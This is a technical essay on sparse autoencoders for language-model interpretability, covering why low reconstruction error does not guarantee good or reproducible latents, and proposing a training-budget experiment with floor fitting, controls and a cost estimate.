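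Follow-up work that Engels and colleagues discuss supports this suspicion. The gap disappeared when the experimenters used a more realistic random error, pointing along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors are therefore probably no more damaging than other changes that resemble real differences between activations. Most of the original gap would then come from the model's weak response to arbitrary directions, which SAE training won't change. The ratio r is still worth recording in a sweep, against either kind of random error, because a change in r between budgets would show that damage was not changing in step with reconstruction error.

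### The same error from different latents

The step from low error to good latents is weaker still, because very different dictionaries can have the same error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for an extreme case in which every activation is a multiple of one direction v. Take a second direction u at right angles to v, and give the SAE two latents that lean away from v on opposite sides:

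d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents are active with the same value, their u parts cancel and their sum points exactly along v. This works for any angle θ below 90° and any choice of u, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero error. If two of these dictionaries use θ = 80° and perpendicular choices of u, every active latent in one has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with every active latent in the other. The middle layer of Pythia-410M is close to this case, because at least 85% of its variance lies along one direction.

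Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found something similar in trained SAEs. He fitted 200 of them to artificial data with known features, some of which tended to appear together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, well below the 0.95 he required. These SAEs also used about ten times as many latents per activation as there were features present, which makes reconstruction easier, so the result doesn't show what would happen at the correct L0. Setting L0 too low also causes wrong latents.

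In language models, the differences at equal error are smaller but measurable. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests encoders that give less weight to the length of the activation when they score a latent. With BatchTopK, they reconstructed activations as well as the standard encoder did. With TopK at a matched L0, they improved the accuracy of single-latent classifiers by 5% to 7%. Interpretability scores hardly differed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. Squared error measures the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, but it doesn't directly measure whether a particular property can still be predicted from the reconstruction.

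### Measuring agreement between seeds

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers often test whether training the same SAE twice from different random seeds produces the same latents. The usual measure is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS). To compute it, they match each latent in the first SAE with the latent in the second whose writing direction is most similar, then average these similarities. Identical dictionaries score 1, even if their latents are in a different order.

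Unrelated dictionaries still score above 0 because each latent is matched to the most similar of thousands of candidates. This baseline rises with the number of latents and falls with the number of entries in the activation. Two random dictionaries of 2,048 latents score about 0.30 if the activations have 128 entries. With 65,536 latents and 2,304 entries, as in many SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they score about 0.09. An MMCS of 0.3 would therefore be no better than chance in the first case but would show a good deal of agreement in the second.

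Stricter measures pair latents one-to-one, so two latents can't have the same partner. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls a latent shared if pairing by reading directions and pairing by writing directions give it the same partner, and both similarities exceed 0.7.

### Agreement rises after the error has levelled off

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu) tracked reconstruction error and the agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds. The main experiment used 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), but within the first tens of epochs the dictionaries agreed no better than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement then rose for more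 than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at a mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) of 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random baseline.

Stopping at epoch 20, when the error was flat, would have given a good reconstruction but a more or less arbitrary set of latents. The latents can keep changing after that because many dictionaries have nearly the same error. The reconstruction loss favours the better ones only slightly, so the SAE drifts towards them slowly. The extra epochs reused the same activations, so longer optimisation alone improved agreement here.

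Liu then checked the pattern on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At layer 21 of the largest, Liu varied the number of latents from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations. With enough training, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline at every width. This removed a threshold in the ratio of latents to effective rank that had seemed to separate stable SAEs from unstable ones. Some of the instability that researchers blamed on width therefore came from undertraining.

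A larger multiple of the baseline can mean less agreement, because the baseline varies between models. Pythia-410M's activations have 1,024 entries, so its baseline is much lower than the arithmetic model's, at about 0.10 to 0.12 for dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 latents. If Liu's dictionaries were in that range, 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline is an MMCS of roughly 0.44 to 0.57. That is below the 0.73 on arithmetic, and it means the average latent's closest match is only loosely similar to it. The models are also small by current standards, and the sweep over widths covers one layer.

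A companion paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, adds stricter checks. When compute was limited and the SAEs trained on stored activations, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity of the writing directions was within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised that similarity. Tests of whether matched latents were active on the same tokens, or had the same effect on the model, lagged behind. Similar directions are thus an early sign of agreement and don't guarantee that two latents do the same job. The paper also treats pairs of seeds as dependent, which matters for error bars: five seeds give ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them. (ICML's website carries the same abstract under a second title, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder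 Decoder Reproducibility*, so the two entries shouldn't count as separate evidence. Neither names its authors, so it would be a guess to credit them to Liu.)

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar lag on Gemma 2 2B when matching latents to those of a long-trained reference SAE. As training increased from 5 to 50 million activations, the share of BatchTopK latents whose encoder and decoder directions matched the same reference latent rose from 67% to 83%, far above the share that met the strict criterion. ReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK on the strict criterion, rising from 28% to 47%. A loose match does not guarantee that two latents respond to similar things. In one loosely matched pair, the latent from the SAE with less training responded to the word "average", while the reference latent responded to mathematical formatting.

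### When agreement misleads

Two SAEs can agree closely for reasons other than learned structure. Liu found that resampling, which gives dead latents new starting weights during training, raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but MMCS then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Probably resampling pointed the restarted latents of both SAEs towards the same poorly reconstructed activations, and further training made those latents diverge.

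A shared starting point has a similar effect. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines archetypal SAEs, which build their latents from a fixed set of averaged activations and had seemed unusually stable across seeds. Their writing directions start out identical whatever the seed, so part of the agreement exists before training. The Gemma comparison may have the same problem. In two of the three matched pairs that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* prints as examples, the latents have the same position number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. If they did, the paper's match rates are probably higher than they would be for SAEs trained from different seeds.

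Researchers also disagree about which SAEs are most reproducible. According to *Ablating Archetypes*, Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, and its earlier version, *Position* (2025), gives TopK as an example of a design that can reach high consistency. Different training lengths could produce a conflict like this. If agreement between TopK SAEs takes fifty times as long to develop as a good reconstruction, a short study and a long one would rank the designs differently.

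### Would enough training make the seeds agree?

Lower reconstruction error may mean better features only for some latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates, for each latent, the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while removing an unstable one makes little difference. This helps explain why the error converges before the features do, as an SAE can reconstruct well once it has found the stable latents. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the same study found that the unstable latents cluster in small subspaces that do reappear across seeds, so two SAEs may learn latents that lie in the same plane but point in different directions.

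If every choice within that plane gives the same error, training for longer can't settle which one is right. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of the latents. When an SAE is not identifiable, disagreement between seeds comes from the design rather than from undertraining. Liu's plateau at 0.73 is consistent with such a limit, although a poor optimiser could also cause it.

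Changing the training method can increase agreement between seeds where longer training doesn't. *Aligned Training* attributes some of the disagreement to the standard SAE's encoder and decoder being free to rotate separately and trade scale. Its method removes much of this freedom. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and k = 20, it gave clearly higher agreement between seeds than standard training did.

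Agreement is also a limited goal, because two SAEs can make the same mistake. Evidence on whether individual latents get better with training is harder to find. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on each latent of several GPT-4 autoencoders to detect known concepts, and the best latent for each concept improved throughout the autoencoders' training. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin tested the quality metrics in SAEBench and found that two shouldn't be used at all, and that the others were noisy and poor at distinguishing SAEs from different stages of training. A benchmark score that stops rising is therefore weak evidence that the latents have stopped improving.

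An SAE can be fully trained by one measure and undertrained by another, as Liu's were at epoch 20. Training could have stopped there if only the reconstruction mattered. But anyone who wanted to name a latent and base an argument on it had good reason to continue, and to train a second SAE from another seed to check that the latent appears in it too.

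## An experiment that could settle the question

One well-planned experiment could fill gaps left by the published studies. Koriagin and colleagues came closest to running it, but they used only three training budgets, one value of k and one seed per run, and they did not splice the reconstructions back into the language model. The protocol below is a new proposal for measuring how much of the damage caused by an SAE disappears when only its training changes. A few extra runs help to identify the cause of the damage that remains.

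### The protocol

1. Choose one language model and one layer. Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 is convenient because the model is small and researchers have already trained many SAEs there.
2. Train BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 and 131,072 latents, each at an L0 of 50 and 200. Compare training lengths only within one of these four settings.
3. Use five budgets that span a factor of 100: 50 million, 160 million, 500 million, 1.6 billion and 5 billion activations.
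4. Train on fresh activations, or on a stored buffer that has passed the test below.
5. Tune the learning rate at every budget, and let each run finish its own schedule.
6. Retrain at the best rate with three new seeds, or six at 500 million and 5 billion. Each seed should change both the initial weights and the order of the data.
7. Splice every SAE into the model on the same million tokens of held-out text. Record the reconstruction error, the rise in cross-entropy, the KL divergence and the actual L0. Also match latents one-to-one between seeds and compare their agreement with that of random dictionaries.
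8. In each setting, fit a curve with a floor to the damage.

BatchTopK makes L0 easy to match, while JumpReLU may work poorly at small budgets. Decode Research warns in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a widely used software library, that JumpReLU with Google DeepMind's original sparsity loss needs many tokens to work well, ideally 2 billion or more. Three of the five budgets fall far short of that. If a finished BatchTopK SAE misses its target L0 on held-out text, the experimenter should adjust its threshold. Decode Research also found that SAEs often train badly with 16-bit numbers, but doesn't know why. Goodfire found little harm from 16-bit weights in its tests, but 32-bit weights would be safer.

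Koriagin and colleagues' tolerance of 0.005 in EV is too loose for choosing a buffer size here. A stricter test is to double the buffer at the largest budget and accept the smaller size only if the damage changes by less than the noise between seeds. Storing 5 billion Gemma 2 2B activations at 16 bits per number (4.6 kilobytes each) would take 23 terabytes, and a buffer of 320 million would take about 1.5 terabytes. Feeding one stream of fresh activations to many SAEs at once avoids storing the activations.

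Four learning rates, each half the one before, cover an eightfold range, wide enough to include the fourfold difference that Gao and colleagues found between the best rates for convergence and for fixed compute. If the best rate is at either end, the experimenter should extend the range. The experimenter should also choose the rate on separate text from the final evaluation, because the best of four noisy results tends to look better than it is.

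### Why checkpoints of one long run mislead

Saving checkpoints during a single run of 5 billion activations would take much less compute than training separately at five budgets, but if the learning rate follows a cosine curve, the checkpoints would differ from complete shorter runs. At 500 million activations, the long run's learning rate is still 98% of its peak. By the end of a complete run of 500 million, the rate would be near zero and the weights would fluctuate much less.

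Suppose complete runs cause 0.120 nats of damage after 500 million activations and 0.110 after 5 billion, and jitter adds 0.015 nats at the peak learning rate. The checkpoints would then show damage falling from 0.135 to 0.110, or by 19%, although training on ten times as many activations reduces it by only 8%. Most of the apparent gain would come from lowering the learning rate, which the shorter run could also do.

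A compromise is to hold the learning rate constant in one long run, copy the SAE at each budget, and lower the rate as each copy trains further. Every copy then finishes its schedule, but all five share a peak rate that may suit only some of them.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The budget sweep uses fresh activations, so a longer run also trains on more varied data. Adding a run that makes ten passes over the same 500 million activations would separate the effect of longer training from the effect of more varied data. Two further comparisons test the other explanations at the largest budget, one by changing the training recipe and one by comparing the two widths. The table shows the expected change in damage if a single cause were responsible for most of it. Changes in the first two columns are relative to one pass over 500 million activations, and those in the last two are relative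 to 5 billion fresh ones.

| Main cause | Ten passes over 500M | 5B fresh activations | New recipe | Eight times the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | Falls | Falls as much | Little change | Little change |
| Too little data | Little change | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Poor recipe | Little change | Little change | Falls | Unpredictable |
| Too narrow | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |
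| Intrinsic limit | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |

If the training recipe is poor, the last column is unpredictable because wide SAEs are harder to train. If most of the added latents die, the wider SAE may do no better than the narrow one. L0 has no column because raising it should reduce damage under every hypothesis. The experiment varies L0 to check whether a conclusion drawn at an L0 of 50 also holds at 200, where the latents are probably less mixed.

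The new recipe could initialise the latents with directions taken from real activations, or use larger batches and average the weights. A short fine-tune on the model's predictions should be a separate run, since it changes the objective as well as the optimisation. If the new recipe reduces the damage, the old one was poor, but a failure would not rule out that another recipe could work.

Real results will probably combine several rows. For example, an SAE might gain 5% from longer training, 20% from a fine-tune and 15% from extra width, and the experiment would measure each contribution.

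### Fitting the floor

The curve for each setting is

damage = floor + B × C^(−β)

where C is training compute. At a fixed width, compute is proportional to the number of training activations, so either will do. For any given β, ordinary least squares finds the best floor and B exactly, and the experimenter only has to scan over β. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* offers a useful precedent from another field, models that predict the forces between atoms. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) averages repeated runs at each data size before fitting and gives a 95% interval for every parameter, including the floor.

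The interval matters because a floor is extrapolated. The following damage figures are invented and lie exactly on a curve with a floor of 0.100 nats. Each tenfold increase in training halves the damage above that floor (β = 0.30).

| Training activations | Damage (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50M | 0.1400 |
| 160M | 0.1283 |
| 500M | 0.1200 |
| 1.6B | 0.1141 |
| 5B | 0.1100 |

Suppose first that the experimenter has only the runs at 50 million, 500 million and 5 billion. When each budget is the same multiple of the one before, three damage figures y₁, y₂ and y₃ give the floor directly:

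floor = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂)

The result is 0.100, as it should be. If noise raises the middle figure by 0.001 and lowers the last by 0.001, the estimated floor drops to 0.088. With the opposite errors, it rises to 0.106. Measurement errors of less than 1% therefore produce estimates that differ by 0.018, because the denominator is a small difference between larger numbers.

The next table compares four designs, assuming a standard error of 0.001 nats for the average at each budget. A floor counts as compatible with the data if some curve with that floor has a sum of squared errors, measured in standard errors, of at most 3.84, the usual 95% limit. The table excludes negative floors because they make no sense here.

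| Budgets | Number | Compatible floors (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50M to 500M | 3 | 0 to 0.117 |
| 50M to 5B | 3 | 0.079 to 0.108 |
| 50M to 5B | 5 | 0.084 to 0.107 |
| 50M to 50B | 7 | 0.095 to 0.103 |

Three training budgets within a factor of ten give almost no information about the floor. The data fit an SAE that more training would eventually make harmless just as well as one that has nearly stopped improving. Widening the range helps most. Adding two budgets within the same hundredfold range narrows the interval by about a fifth and makes it possible to test the shape of the curve, which three points can't do. The last design would give a much better answer for about ten times the compute.

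*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) reports the same narrowing as more points are added to a fit, and chooses between curves by how well they predict points left out. In the invented data, fitting a power law without a floor to the four smaller budgets predicts damage of 0.106 at 5 billion. The measured 0.110 is about three combined standard errors higher, which is evidence for a floor. The same fit gives an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.30, which illustrates Zaher and colleagues' warning that ignoring a floor makes the exponent too small.

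Koriagin and colleagues fitted one law to all widths and budgets together. Such a law has five unknowns, and *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that this form can extrapolate badly. On artificial data, two curves fitted within 1% of the best possible fitting loss, but at 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the predictions of all near-optimal fits, and they provide an algorithm that finds the limits of that range by ruling out whole regions of parameter values. Fitting each setting separately reduces the ambiguity, but predictions should still be reported as a range.

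### A decision rule

The floor is too uncertain to decide the matter. With five budgets in the example, unlimited further training could remove anywhere from 3% to 24% of the damage left after 5 billion activations. A better basis is the share of damage that ten times the compute removes, because the experimenter can measure it without extrapolating:

share removed = 1 − damage at 5B / damage at 500M

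A budget of 500 million activations is a reasonable starting point because many published SAEs had about that much training. Before any runs start, the experimenter could adopt these rules for each setting:

- If the whole 95% interval for the share is above 25%, undertraining is a major cause of the damage at 500 million.
- If the whole interval is below 10%, it is a minor cause.
- Otherwise, the result is undecided or intermediate, and the experimenter reports the interval.

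The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Karvonen's fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the damage with 5% of the training budget, so removing less than 10% with ten times as much training would be a small improvement for that much training.

In the invented data, the share removed is 8.3%. With a standard error of 0.001 nats at both budgets, the interval runs from 6.1% to 10.5%, so the result is narrowly undecided. If three seeds gave that standard error, six would lower it to 0.0007 and the upper end of the interval to 9.9%. The protocol therefore has extra seeds at these two budgets. The number of seeds has to be set beforehand, since adding them until the interval clears a threshold would bias the result. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread between seeds, so it makes sense to pool the spread across budgets within a setting if it looks similar at each.

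Agreement between seeds should be judged separately from damage. If agreement is still rising when damage has levelled off, an experimenter who cares about individual latents should count the SAE as undertrained.

### A control with a known answer

Nobody knows the lowest error an SAE could reach on Gemma, but *SynthSAEBench* provides artificial data for which it can be calculated. Each activation has 768 entries and is a sum of some of 16,384 known directions plus a constant offset. The data has no added noise or curved shapes. An SAE with 16,384 latents pointing along the true directions could therefore reconstruct every activation exactly if its encoder supplied the right values, and its L0 would average 34.

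The benchmark's recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, deliberately too few, to imitate SAEs for language models. The full width is more useful for this control because the lowest possible error there is zero. Data shouldn't be too scarce, since the rarest features appear about once in 2,000 samples and even 20 million samples contain about 10,000 examples of each.

The experimenter would train the autoencoder at five budgets from 20 million to 2 billion samples and fit the same curve as before, but to reconstruction error, because there is no language model whose loss could be measured. If the fitted floor were 0.05, it would have to come from the optimiser, the encoder or the fit itself, since the synthetic data impose no such limit. A similar floor in the reconstruction error on Gemma would then be weak evidence of an intrinsic limit. If the synthetic floor were close to zero, a large floor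 on Gemma would be stronger evidence, though real activations could simply be harder to optimise.

Chanin's "perfect oracle" also gives a reference point for a narrow version of the control, in which SAEs have 4,096 latents. The oracle's latents are the 4,096 most common true features, and their values are exactly right. A trained SAE may reach lower error by mixing features, so the oracle's error isn't necessarily the lowest possible at that width. But if a trained SAE has higher error than the oracle at the same L0, a better solution exists.

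The experimenter should record both the SAE's reconstruction error and how well it recovers the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE with k = 100 explained 89% of the variance on this benchmark, but the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was only 0.49. A TopK SAE with the same k explained 95%, with a similarity of 0.83. The paper also recommends training baselines with a frozen encoder or decoder on the same data. If an SAE with frozen directions scores as well as a normal one on some metric, that metric can't show whether longer training improves the directions.

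### Searching for better codes with a frozen decoder

The second control tests whether the remaining error comes from the SAE's directions or from its choice of latents. After training, the experimenter freezes the decoder, discards the encoder and searches for the best set of latents and values for each held-out activation, keeping L0 the same. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) calls this inference-time optimisation. It also proves that a standard encoder can't find the right latents and values for every activation, even under conditions where a better method could.

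*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that such a gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. Running the search at every budget helps to distinguish a gap caused by limited expressiveness from one caused by insufficient training. In this invented example, both codes go through the splice test.

| Budget | Damage with the encoder | Damage with the search | Gap |
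|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.012 |
| 5B | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.008 |

Longer training reduced the damage by 0.010 nats. Of that, 0.006 came from better directions and 0.004 from the encoder getting better at using them. If the gap stopped shrinking at 0.008, the encoder's design would be the likely cause, and further training of the same SAE would not close it.

Gradient pursuit can miss the best code and so underestimate the gap, and it minimises squared error rather than damage. A stronger search can also lower error without identifying the true features better. On *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs trained with matching pursuit, a similar step-by-step method, explained more variance as the true features overlapped more, but they matched those features less well. Running gradient pursuit on the synthetic SAEs first would show whether it selects latents for features that are present.

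### What it would cost

A SAEBench author estimates that training six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B costs about $1, including the cost of generating the activations. The SAEs have about 16,000 latents and are each trained on 200 million tokens. Together they use 1.2 billion activations, so training costs about $0.83 per billion. If cost is proportional to width, training an SAE with 131,072 latents would cost about $6.70 per billion activations.

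Trying four learning rates at all five budgets takes 29 billion activations in each setting, and the repeat seeds take another 38 billion. With two values of L0, the total is about 135 billion for each width. The extra runs in the table, at one L0 and both widths, are three with ten passes, four to tune a new recipe and three to repeat it.

| Part | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Main sweep, 16,384 latents | $110 |
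| Main sweep, 131,072 latents | $900 |
| Ten-pass and new-recipe runs | $375 |
| Synthetic control | $360 |
| Total | about $1,750 |

The cost estimate for the synthetic experiment starts from *SynthSAEBench*'s figure of 15 to 20 minutes for 200 million samples on one H100 graphics processor. It assumes that a run at the full width takes four times as long, that the experiment uses four learning rates and three further seeds, and that the processor costs $3 an hour.

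The real cost could easily be two or three times as high, because the estimate leaves out failed runs, the splice tests and the frozen-decoder search, and assumes that several SAEs share each stream of activations, as in the $1 figure. Decode Research warn that encoding with matching pursuit can be 10 to 100 times slower than with a normal encoder, so the search should use only a sample of the held-out text. Even so, a small research group could afford the experiment. Dropping the wide SAEs would save most of the money, but the existing evidence suggests that they have the most left to gain.

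### What a null result would not show

If ten times the training removes less than 10% of the damage in all four settings, it is unlikely that the SAEs at 500 million activations had simply stopped too early. The remaining damage might still not be intrinsic, because a different objective, encoder or optimiser might remove it. Similar damage at both widths would strengthen the case for a limit in the activations, but a flaw in the training recipe could also cause it at both widths.

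The result would also be limited to one layer of one small model and to dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Applying it to an SAE with 16 million latents would require extrapolating more than a hundredfold in width. The experiment could not rule out a sudden improvement after 5 billion activations, although the published training curves give little reason to expect one.

The experiment could also miss failures on rare concepts. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens occurs about 500 times in 5 billion, which may be too few for the SAE to learn it properly. Even if splicing in the SAE raised the model's loss by a full nat on every such token, the average damage would rise by only 0.0000001 nats, one ten-thousandth of the standard error in the example. Someone who wants latents for rare concepts would have to test for those concepts directly, on text chosen to contain them.
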